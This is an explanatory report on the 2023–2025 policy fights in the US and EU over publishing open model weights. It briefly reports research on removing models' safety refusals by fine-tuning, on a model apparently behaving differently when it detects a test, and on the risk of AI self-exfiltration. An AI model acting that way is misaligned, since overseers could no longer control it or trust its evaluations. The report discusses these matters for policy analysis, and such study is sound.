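# Who fought over open model weights, with what arguments and to what effect: the United States and the European Union, 2023 to 2025

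## What open model weights are and how a law could restrict them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the model's design, can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union considered whether developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. Open-source programmers, crypto and venture-capital investors, university researchers, civil-liberties groups and people who worked in defence joined the debate, most of them with arguments from earlier disputes.

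### What publishing the weights does

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens. It turns the tokens into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the weights by having the model predict the next token over and over in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions better. The trained weights are stored as an ordinary computer file. At two bytes a weight, a common way of storing them, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

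With a closed model, the developer keeps that file on its own servers. Users reach the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. The developer sees the requests, can refuse some of them or close an account, and can replace the model at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the file and run it on their own or rented computers, and the developer doesn't see how they use it. That suits a hospital or a bank that cannot send its records to an outside company, and it lets researchers study the model's internal workings. The best closed models are still ahead of the best open-weight ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts their lead at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*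 (2026) puts it at only several months.

Most of the worry about open weights comes from fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model to change how it behaves. Developers use it to make a raw text predictor follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the weights can use it to adapt the model to a minority language or to medical notes, but also to remove the refusals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation used in the main training run. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models with clever prompts or by fine-tuning through an API, but the developer can watch for abuse and respond. A developer who plans to publish the weights can leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist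 hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

Nobody can recall weights after publication. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, which stops many casual abusers but doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent. Users of that system pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. The publisher of an open model also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as the owner of a closed model can, and has to rely on people to install a better version.

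Some users download models for the same permanence that alarms regulators. A downloaded model keeps working when a company changes its terms or retires a product. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that its members valued reliability, privacy and independence from unstable platforms.

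### Between private and open source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access that developers can choose from. The table below describes them in simpler words, and the example in its last row comes from Lee and colleagues.

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app or website | Use the model inside that product | Midjourney v7 |
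| An API | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adjust the model on the company's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits | All of this, for any purpose | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

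The legal fight is about the public release of model weights. Many people call any model with public weights "open source", but that term is stricter and its meaning for AI is still disputed.

A licence can limit what people may do with weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% carried permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and only 21% came with an acceptable-use policy. Even with such a policy, the developer often has no practical way to detect a breach. This is one reason people who want limits turn to legislation.

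### How the question became public in 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (learned numbers, nearly all of them weights). Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The weights leaked on 3 March, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). Someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent. CyberScoop reported that week, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that the leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model open to the public. Meta tried to have copies taken down, with little success, and defended its way of releasing models.

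Three months later two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, which Senator Hawley's office (2023) published, they granted that open access helps science, exposes flaws and keeps a few firms from dominating the field, although the letter has a reputation as an attack on open AI. But they objected that a released model "will always be available to bad actors", and that LLaMA would write a note impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also asked whether Meta had a policy for withholding models that were highly capable at certain tasks or exceeded a certain size. Much of the later legislation tried to set similar thresholds.

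Meta in effect answered on 18 July, when it released Llama 2 with downloadable weights, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for the first model and argued that openness was safer, because many outsiders could test the models and find faults quickly. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask for permission, and it barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a rival language model. The earlier leak now mattered little, because one of the largest technology companies was releasing its weights by choice and lawmakers had to decide whether to let it.

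### Five ways to restrict release

A law can restrict the publication of model weights in several ways, and a group that opposes one may accept another. The simplest is a ban on publishing the weights of some class of model. Björkegren notes that proposals to prohibit the release of weights for sufficiently powerful systems circulated widely, including one for the 2024 AI summit in South Korea.

A licensing law requires developers to get permission in advance. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, published the day after the letter to Zuckerberg, includes a licence requirement for anyone working on generative AI models (those that produce text, images and the like). Such a rule would cover both closed and open models, but if the regulator required licence holders to control how people use their models, no one who publishes weights could qualify.

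Export controls forbid sending an item abroad, or to certain foreigners, without approval. Anyone in the world can download published weights, so applying such a control to them amounts to a ban on publishing them. The US Commerce Department avoided this in January 2025 by excluding published weights from a rule that put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control. Four months later it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

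Developer liability makes the developer answerable in court for harm that other people do with the model, without forbidding anything in advance. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed new liability rules in 2023. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) explains that the interpretation of such rules matters because, if developers are responsible however others adapt their models, an open developer bears the risk of uses it can neither see nor stop.

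The last route is to impose a duty that a publisher of weights cannot perform, in a law that may not mention publication. If a statute requires every developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, a company with a closed model can turn off its servers, but a company that has published the weights cannot comply. Critics of SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024, read its shutdown requirement this way. Watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output so that software can recognise it as machine-made, raises a similar difficulty because a person who runs the model at home can remove the code that adds the signal. Disputes over such clauses are hard to settle because it may be correct to read the same words as either an ordinary safety rule or a ban.

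### Training compute as a legal threshold

Any such law has to define which models it covers. Most recent proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

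Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares small developers. It roughly tracks ability, since models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and better prediction tends to bring wider skills. Direct tests of what a model can do would be a closer guide to danger, but they are harder to carry out and can only be run once the model exists.

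For many language models a short formula gives the answer. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, approximates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its guess, and working out how to correct the weights costs about twice as much again. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a convenient test, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both inputs, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

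6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure that Meta published. It is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would not move the model across either threshold. Meta's paper also puts the model at almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2, released a year earlier, which means that Llama 2 used about 8 × 10^23, far below both thresholds.

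Compute is a crude measure of danger, because better methods let developers reach a given ability with less of it every year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts for the state's governor, adds that training compute ignores how widely people use a model, and that developers have been moving computation from training to when the model answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four known ways to get leading abilities from a model that stays under a training threshold, one of which is to fine-tune a smaller existing model. The European Commission's counting rules also leave a gap, because they exclude the compute used to build a large model when a developer trains a small one to imitate it.

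Heim and Koessler and the California experts reach much the same conclusion, that a threshold works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Other proposals rely far more on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set a cap on training compute. The caps run from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold range. Two of the four would have forbidden Meta to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and the other two would have put it under licensing or monitoring. The threshold alone therefore gives very little indication of how strict a law is.

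### Coalitions, and how to tell whether they mattered

A coalition is a set of groups that press for the same decision over time. Its members may share a belief, for example that publishing weights is a form of speech that the state should not license. Or they may form an alliance of convenience, wanting the same decision for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described the second kind in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought the trade sinful. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same laws because they closed legal competitors for a day. The Baptists argued for the laws in public, and the two groups never needed to meet.

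Both sides of the fight over weights include parties with a financial interest in the outcome. A company that sells access to a closed model gains if the law keeps free competitors away, and Björkegren reports the observation that developers became secretive around the time their models became worth money. On the other side, the senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but distinguishing them from principled objections helps predict when a coalition will split. If legislators exempt small companies from a bill, an investor in small companies may stop opposing it, while a group that objects to licensing speech has no reason to stop.

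Whether a coalition changed a law is a separate and harder question. Three kinds of evidence bear on it. The first is wording, when a clause in the final text follows language that the coalition proposed and that earlier drafts lacked. The second is timing, when the change comes soon after the coalition acted and before anything else that could explain it. The third is access, when members of the coalition met, advised or worked for the people who drafted the law.

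Each of these signs of influence has other possible explanations. Similar wording may come from an older text that both sides copied, such as a standard definition of open-source software. A change that follows a lobbying campaign may owe more to an election, a new model from China, or a stronger group that wanted the same thing. Officials often invite people who already agree with them, so access may be a result of the policy rather than its cause. The groups' own claims are unreliable, because their supporters like to hear about victories and their opponents like to blame them for defeats. It is usually most useful to check what a lawmaker said before the campaign began. If a lawmaker had publicly taken one position, then adopted the coalition's position and wording with no outside event in between, influence is the most likely explanation. If the lawmaker had held that view all along,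 the coalition may have added little beyond encouragement.

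## The case for restricting release, and who made it

The programmers, investors, academics and civil-liberties groups who defended open weights were mostly answering one argument. MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, set out nearly all of it in a ten-page comment to NTIA. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can take back weights after publication.
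2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with a model that they run themselves.
4. Some future model will give serious help to people who want to cause mass harm.
5. So developers should publish the weights of powerful models only after tests, or only with permission.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back, stop users from removing the safeguards, or monitor how the model is used. This is true of harmless models too, so it is an argument for restricting release only if the model is dangerous.

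### Release is irreversible

Seger, Dreksler and twenty colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that publishing a model has no "undo" function. They added that corrected versions do little against the most worrying users, because someone who wants to exploit a flaw has reason to keep the flawed copy.

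A developer can later publish a safe model it wrongly withheld, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. That is a reason to wait when in doubt, and it fits Seger and colleagues' recommendation that some models should stay closed "at least initially".

Opponents accept that copies persist, but object that withholding a model achieves little if somebody else soon publishes one as good. MIRI estimated in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about two years, since Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, was roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from March 2022. The reviews from 2026 put the gap at less than a year, or only several months. One company's restraint therefore gains little time, and the case for restricting release depends on a rule that binds every developer, including the Chinese companies that now publish the strongest open models.

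### Safeguards come off

There is strong evidence that refusals are easy to remove. MIRI relied on experiments from late 2023. In one, *BadLlama*, researchers removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. In another, a team from Princeton and other institutions got a smaller Llama 2 chat model, which had refused almost every harmful request, to comply with about 80% of them.

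The same team did much the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. So closed models have this weakness too, and MIRI granted that attackers may find new tricks more easily than owners can prevent them. But OpenAI can still respond to abuse of its model, while Meta can't do anything about a copy of Llama 2 on someone's laptop.

Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive publication. In 2024 MIRI called this work promising but warned that it would help only with models that lacked the dangerous ability in the first place. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked best so far. In a 2025 biology experiment, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models trained this way resisted up to 300 million tokens of hostile further training, though they could still use dangerous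 information when a user supplied it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, has pointed to research on modular training by his company and AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer.

This work weakens the argument where a developer can identify and remove the dangerous knowledge. It probably helps much less with hacking, which relies on the same programming skill that makes a model useful.

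### Use goes unmonitored

MIRI argued that monitoring the users of a closed model reduces the risk, and that other AI systems could do the monitoring to protect users' privacy. People who run a downloaded model escape this monitoring, which many defenders of open weights count as a benefit. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by a writer who worries about superintelligent AI, says open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, and compares the alternative to serfdom under a few companies. Whether catching abuse is worth the loss of that ownership depends on how much damage the model can do.

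MIRI also worried that even without a malicious user, a sufficiently capable AI might copy its own weights to a place where its developer could no longer control it, which researchers call self-exfiltration. A large company might eventually learn to prevent this, but if it published the weights, thousands of less careful people could run the same system without those precautions. MIRI thought that the models of 2024 probably couldn't self-exfiltrate.

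### Some future model will be dangerous

Almost everyone who argued for restricting release in 2023 and 2024 conceded that existing models were not yet dangerous enough to justify it. MIRI even saw outside researchers' access to weights as a reason to make current models more open. It feared that later models would help people make biological or chemical weapons, or attack critical infrastructure.

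Seger and colleagues also argued that the good record of open-source software didn't settle whether to release model weights. When programmers publish ordinary code, many people can find a bug and someone can usually fix it. Flaws in a model take longer to study, often can't be fully fixed, and may persist in every product built on it. Attackers can also search the weights for exploits and train the model to do new things. The group therefore expected openness to favour attackers more as models improved.

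The main objection came from academics, who said the relevant figure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. NTIA found in 2024 that the evidence on this was too thin to justify restrictions, though it kept the option open. Amodei replied in 2026 that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case.

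Astral Codex Ten accepts the danger but makes a different objection. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack will frighten governments into acting. It concludes that safety advocates should save their political capital for threats that give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. The post admits that a small attack may not come in time, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing quickly. Another argument against waiting is that released weights can't be recalled, so a ban passed after the first attack can stop the next model but not the one the attackers used.

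### Release should depend on tests or permission

MIRI proposed a demanding test for publishing model weights. A skilled evaluator uses every known way of improving the model to draw out its full abilities, and tries to get meaningful help with a task such as making a biological weapon. If the evaluator fails, the developer may publish.

But MIRI also held that no current method can establish the limits of a model's abilities. Someone may invent a technique after release that makes the model more capable, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test, as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus seemed to do. Together, these claims turn a conditional rule into a ban on publishing powerful models, at least until the science of testing improves. People who trust the tests more can accept the same rule and expect many models to pass.

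Requiring permission to release a model also has limited reach. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked whether a US ban would simply move the open-source community to Europe. Supporters of restriction usually respond by proposing an international agreement, which is far harder to get than a national law.

### Those who wanted a ban

The best-known proposal for a ban came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Gladstone urged the authorities to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail for offenders. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's 247-page report for $250,000 in November 2022 and received it in February 2024. The department did not adopt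 the report's conclusions, and the first page carries a disclaimer.

The published summary of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is milder. It calls for a federal agency with the power to license AI development and for civil and criminal liability, and it describes open-access models as especially prone to spread. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source is generally wonderful and that his team had looked hard for an alternative to restricting it. They were persuaded by how easily safeguards can be removed and by the fact that after a bad release "all you can do is just take the damage". Gladstone also had little faith in testing. According to The Decoder, it warned that developers who know an assessment's questions beforehand can tune a model to pass it.

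The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a similar position. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asks the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Neither group wanted to ban open models in general. The effect of their proposals would depend on which models were restricted, and Gladstone left that decision to the future regulator.

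### Those who wanted duties

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked for much less in their June 2023 letter to Meta, published by Senator Hawley's office. They complained that Meta seemed to have given LLaMA to researchers without a meaningful risk assessment, although a leak was foreseeable. They asked the company nine questions, including whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted testing environment instead. They judged that closed models were easier to update and control "at least at this stage", and admitted that criminals had misused ChatGPT too. They did not call for a ban, though Hawley's licensing proposal the next day could have had that effect.

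Seger and colleagues wanted rigorous risk assessments that account for later fine-tuning, and listed liability, fines and licensing as ways for governments to enforce them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed joint and several liability for harm from advanced general-purpose systems. Under that rule, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible, so a publisher of weights could have to pay for a crime that someone else committed with them.

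The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024) opposed wholesale restrictions and recommended a lighter duty of "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk. Open developers can comply with that, whereas they cannot monitor every user.

Astral Codex Ten reports that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral on open weights by 2026, and that the few whose policies were incompatible with open weights regarded the conflict as collateral damage. This describes the groups that wanted duties fairly well, but MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had addressed the weights directly in 2024.

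### Child safety and image models

Child-safety groups had a different case because they were dealing with crimes that were already happening and did not need to predict what a future model might do.

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Fortune (2023) that a dataset scraped from the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation, if it was made at all. LAION took the dataset down and eight months later released a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links removed.

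Thiel then asked for the "tainted models" themselves to be withdrawn. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face that August, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called this a planned retirement. Stanford had identified that version as the most popular model for making explicit images, and existing copies still work.

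The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. It notes that open-source video models became much more widely available during the year. It also cautions that the total depends partly on where its analysts look, so the figures can't show how much of the rise is due to open models.

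The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) asks the EU to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in every form. A ban on open weights is not among the charity's main demands. The UK government has proposed letting approved developers and charities test whether models can generate such abuse material, which would allow a developer to look for the problem before release, while it can still change the model.

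### Did closed-model companies want to hold back rivals?

Critics of these proposals often allege regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Companies that sell models have a clear motive, since free models compete with theirs, and there is some evidence that they have tried to influence regulation. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a new AI regulator in testimony to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee three weeks before the senators wrote to Meta. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of lobbying for developer licensing and export controls on leading models.

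That doesn't show that either company wrote the case against open weights. The order of events in 2023 doesn't show that Altman prompted the letter, and MIRI, which sells no models, made a stricter argument than the companies did. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said there were "many paths to safe and beneficial AI" and praised free-market competition.

The charge that safety arguments serve commercial interests returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models. Nvidia's chief executive led an industry letter against restricting open weights. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, but Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that all three still depended on selling access to closed models, so commercial interest alone can't explain the split. David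 Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or the Chinese army. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Startups and academics with weaker models would be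 exempt.

Critics replied that the testing could have the same effect as a ban. Astral Codex Ten called the statement ambiguous because Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous hacking abilities, and the industry expected open models to have such abilities within a year. In June, Amodei had gone further, saying that the government should be able to stop the deployment of models that present unacceptable risks (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*).

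Amodei argued that testing should decide whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk. If examiners assess a model together with the controls around it, a closed model can pass where an equally capable open one fails. Supporters of restriction would call that result accurate, since the closed model's owner can monitor its users and cut them off. Such tests would also be good for Anthropic's business. Amodei added that testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part, because an American rule alone would leave companies such as Moonshot free to publish.

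## Open-source developers and the claim that publishing is not selling

Open-source programmers argued that someone who publishes code for free has not sold anything, so the law should put its duties on whoever turns the code into a product. This objection to restrictions did not depend on how dangerous a model might be. The programmers had already been making the same argument in Brussels about ordinary software.

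### The fight over the Cyber Resilience Act

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, traces this lobbying to the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. Its policy manager Peter Cihon called that law a "wake-up call" in Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*. Many programmers got involved, and the final text exempted open-source platforms from the duty to filter uploads for copyrighted material.

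The Cyber Resilience Act posed a bigger threat. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make sellers of software and connected devices meet security standards, and to extend the CE mark, a maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules, to software. *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) was meant to exempt free and open-source software supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". But it suggested that charging for technical support could count as commercial activity, and many open-source projects use income from support to pay their programmers. GitHub's *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023) cited the example of NLnet Labs, a non-profit that gives its software away and sells support for it.

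The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejected the commercial test altogether. In *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous*, it argued that the people who write a program often have no part in others' commercial use of it. It wanted the law to apply only from the point of commercial deployment, and only to those who profit directly from that deployment.

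GitHub's best evidence for this was the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-rating company. Attackers stole the data of nearly 150 million people because Equifax had not installed a fix that the software's programmers had already written. The example is less helpful for deciding who should act when nobody has written a fix.

The groups also joined the debate late. In *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (Harris, 2023), the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and about ten other bodies complained that they had no established relationship with the lawmakers, even though open-source code made up more than 70% of the software in European digital products. They sent a second letter that September, shortly before the final negotiations (Eclipse Foundation, 2023).

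Lawmakers adopted the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in October 2024. It gave the groups much of what they had asked for:

| Request in January 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Cover only a "paid or monetised product" | Covers open-source software only if its maker monetises it |
| Leave out stand-alone components | Covers a component only if its original maker monetises it |
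| Leave out paid support and sponsorship | Support may count as commercial if it earns more than it costs; donations don't count unless the recipient seeks a profit |
| Don't treat code-hosting sites as distributors | Hosting alone doesn't make a site a distributor |
| Put the exemption in a binding article | The detailed test stays in the recitals, the explanatory preamble |

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds open-source code into its product must check that code, fix any flaws and, where appropriate, share the fixes with the code's maintainers. The law also created the role of open-source software steward for foundations and companies that support a project over time without selling it. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, who can't fine them. Most of the law applies only from December 2027, so nobody yet knows how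 well it works.

The final wording suggests that the groups had some influence. The Commission had used "monetises" in its proposal, but only for companies that earn money from other services on a software platform. GitHub asked for monetisation to be the general test, and in the final law it more or less is. But the groups were correcting a draft by a Commission that had wanted to spare open source from the start.

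### The argument applied to models

The fullest version of the AI argument is in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 paper by EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION, Creative Commons (which writes free copyright licences) and Open Future, a European think tank. The groups drew three rules from the unfinished software negotiations: free supply is exempt, development is exempt, and duties fall on whoever makes the finished product.

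They distinguish a component from a product. Weights do nothing until someone adds software to run them, and the same file may be used to sort job applications or write birthday poems. The publisher can't know how the model will be used, but the company that builds the application does and can test the model for that purpose, so they argue that the duties belong to that company. The Commission's original AI Act proposal of 2021 worked roughly this way. It covered high-risk systems on the market or in service, and a model fell outside it until someone built the model into such a system.

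The groups also argued that volunteers could not do a vendor's paperwork. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act with a new Article 28b, which set duties for every developer of a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have needed a quality management system, which usually requires a final product to measure against and staff who know the law. They would have had to log energy use, although volunteers who borrow a computing cluster don't control its meters. They would also have had to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI spent nearly three years as an informal group before it became a legal entity, so during that time there would have been no organisation to keep the documents. The argument is good for small groups but weaker for Meta, which has plenty of lawyers.

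The last step in the argument is that openness lets outsiders do some of the inspecting. When the photo app Lensa turned women's pictures into sexualised portraits, a reporter traced the problem to particular training images in LAION-5B, where Stanford's researchers later found the child abuse material. Outsiders found the problem both times, but they needed the training data, which many publishers of weights keep private.

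### The letter of 14 April 2023

In April, three days before the open letter on the Cyber Resilience Act, eight organisations had sent a shorter version of this case to the members of Parliament leading the work on the AI Act, including Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. According to Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), the eight were the six that later wrote the July paper, plus Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe, a think tank that also signed the Cyber Resilience Act letter.

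Open Future's full letter, *AI Act open source exemption*, includes in a footnote the 23 March draft that its signatories objected to. The draft exempted free and open-source "AI components", including models and data, unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a system that was high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. The draft's final sentence withdrew the exemption from general-purpose models. The signatories accepted duties for high-risk systems and for anything a company deployed commercially. They asked the Parliament to delete only that final sentence before a vote on 26 April.

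Their main example was a set of language models for research that EleutherAI had just released. They described it as 154 models for each of 16 architectures, each of which would need an entry in an EU database:

154 × 16 = 2,464 registrations

They rounded this to nearly 2,500. The July paper describes the release more exactly as 16 models of a single architecture, each with 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers compare checkpoints to study, for instance, how a model comes to repeat passages from its training data.

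The figure therefore assumes that officials would count every checkpoint as a separate model. They might have accepted 16 entries, or one, but EleutherAI couldn't rely on that. Even the largest model has only 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 1/400 of the AI Act's eventual threshold of 10^25. The example is a strong objection to a rule for general-purpose models of every size, but it has little bearing on a rule for the largest ones.

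Despite the letter's main request, the Parliament's June text still denied the exemption to foundation models, though it kept passages protecting collaborative development and the hosting of components.

### Two hard cases

The open-source groups had largely conceded that a company is selling when it publishes weights so that customers will rent its computers to run them. GitHub's proposed wording for the Cyber Resilience Act counted software as a paid product if its maker provided a platform "through which the manufacturer monetises other services", and the March draft of the AI Act exemption had almost the same phrase. But under that draft, putting a model in an open repository did not count as placing it on the market. A lawyer could therefore have argued either side if a company uploaded its weights to Hugging Face and sold the hosting on its own site.

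Other motives are harder to classify. A chip maker may publish a model to sell more chips, and a social network may publish one to weaken its rivals. Neither charges for the model nor needs a platform that earns money from it. The final Cyber Resilience Act lists "an intention to monetise" as a possible sign of commercial activity. This covers more cases, but officials have to work out what a company intended.

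A model that people can use without any further product is a more serious problem for the argument. The July paper describes open foundation models as mainly research artifacts, which people should adapt before using. That fitted EleutherAI's models, which only continued a text, but not the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had released eight days before the paper. By then anyone could also get llama.cpp, a free program that ran Meta's models on an ordinary computer. It stored each weight in as little as four bits, so a model with 7 billion weights fitted into a normal machine's memory (Lee, Li and Widder, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, 2026).

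Someone with both files has a working chatbot, and there is no company between the publisher and the user to take on the duties. The duties then fall on the user, and a user who wants help with a crime won't carry out a risk assessment.

The groups could still say that the publisher had charged nothing. They read the Cyber Resilience Act drafts as letting a non-profit give away even a finished application without taking on a vendor's duties. But a free word processor can do little damage, and giving a model away doesn't make it safer. The claim that publishing is not selling is a good reason to spare publishers the duties of sellers, but it doesn't rebut MIRI's argument, which applies whether or not anyone pays.

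### What the July paper asked for

The July paper's most important proposal partly addresses this difficulty. After the Parliament kept its exclusion, the six groups stopped asking for a simple exemption and suggested two levels of duty. Every foundation model on the market or in service would need risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. Heavier duties, such as the quality management system, would apply only to models that a company deployed commercially or that passed a threshold. A new EU AI Office would set and review the threshold.

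The other four recommendations were more technical. The groups wanted the Act to define "AI component", which the Parliament's text did not do, and to state clearly that developing components together and sharing them in public repositories would not trigger its requirements. They asked for an AI Office that would work with open-source developers. They also wanted researchers to be allowed to run limited tests in real conditions, because the Parliament's wording seemed to rule out public demonstrations of a model.

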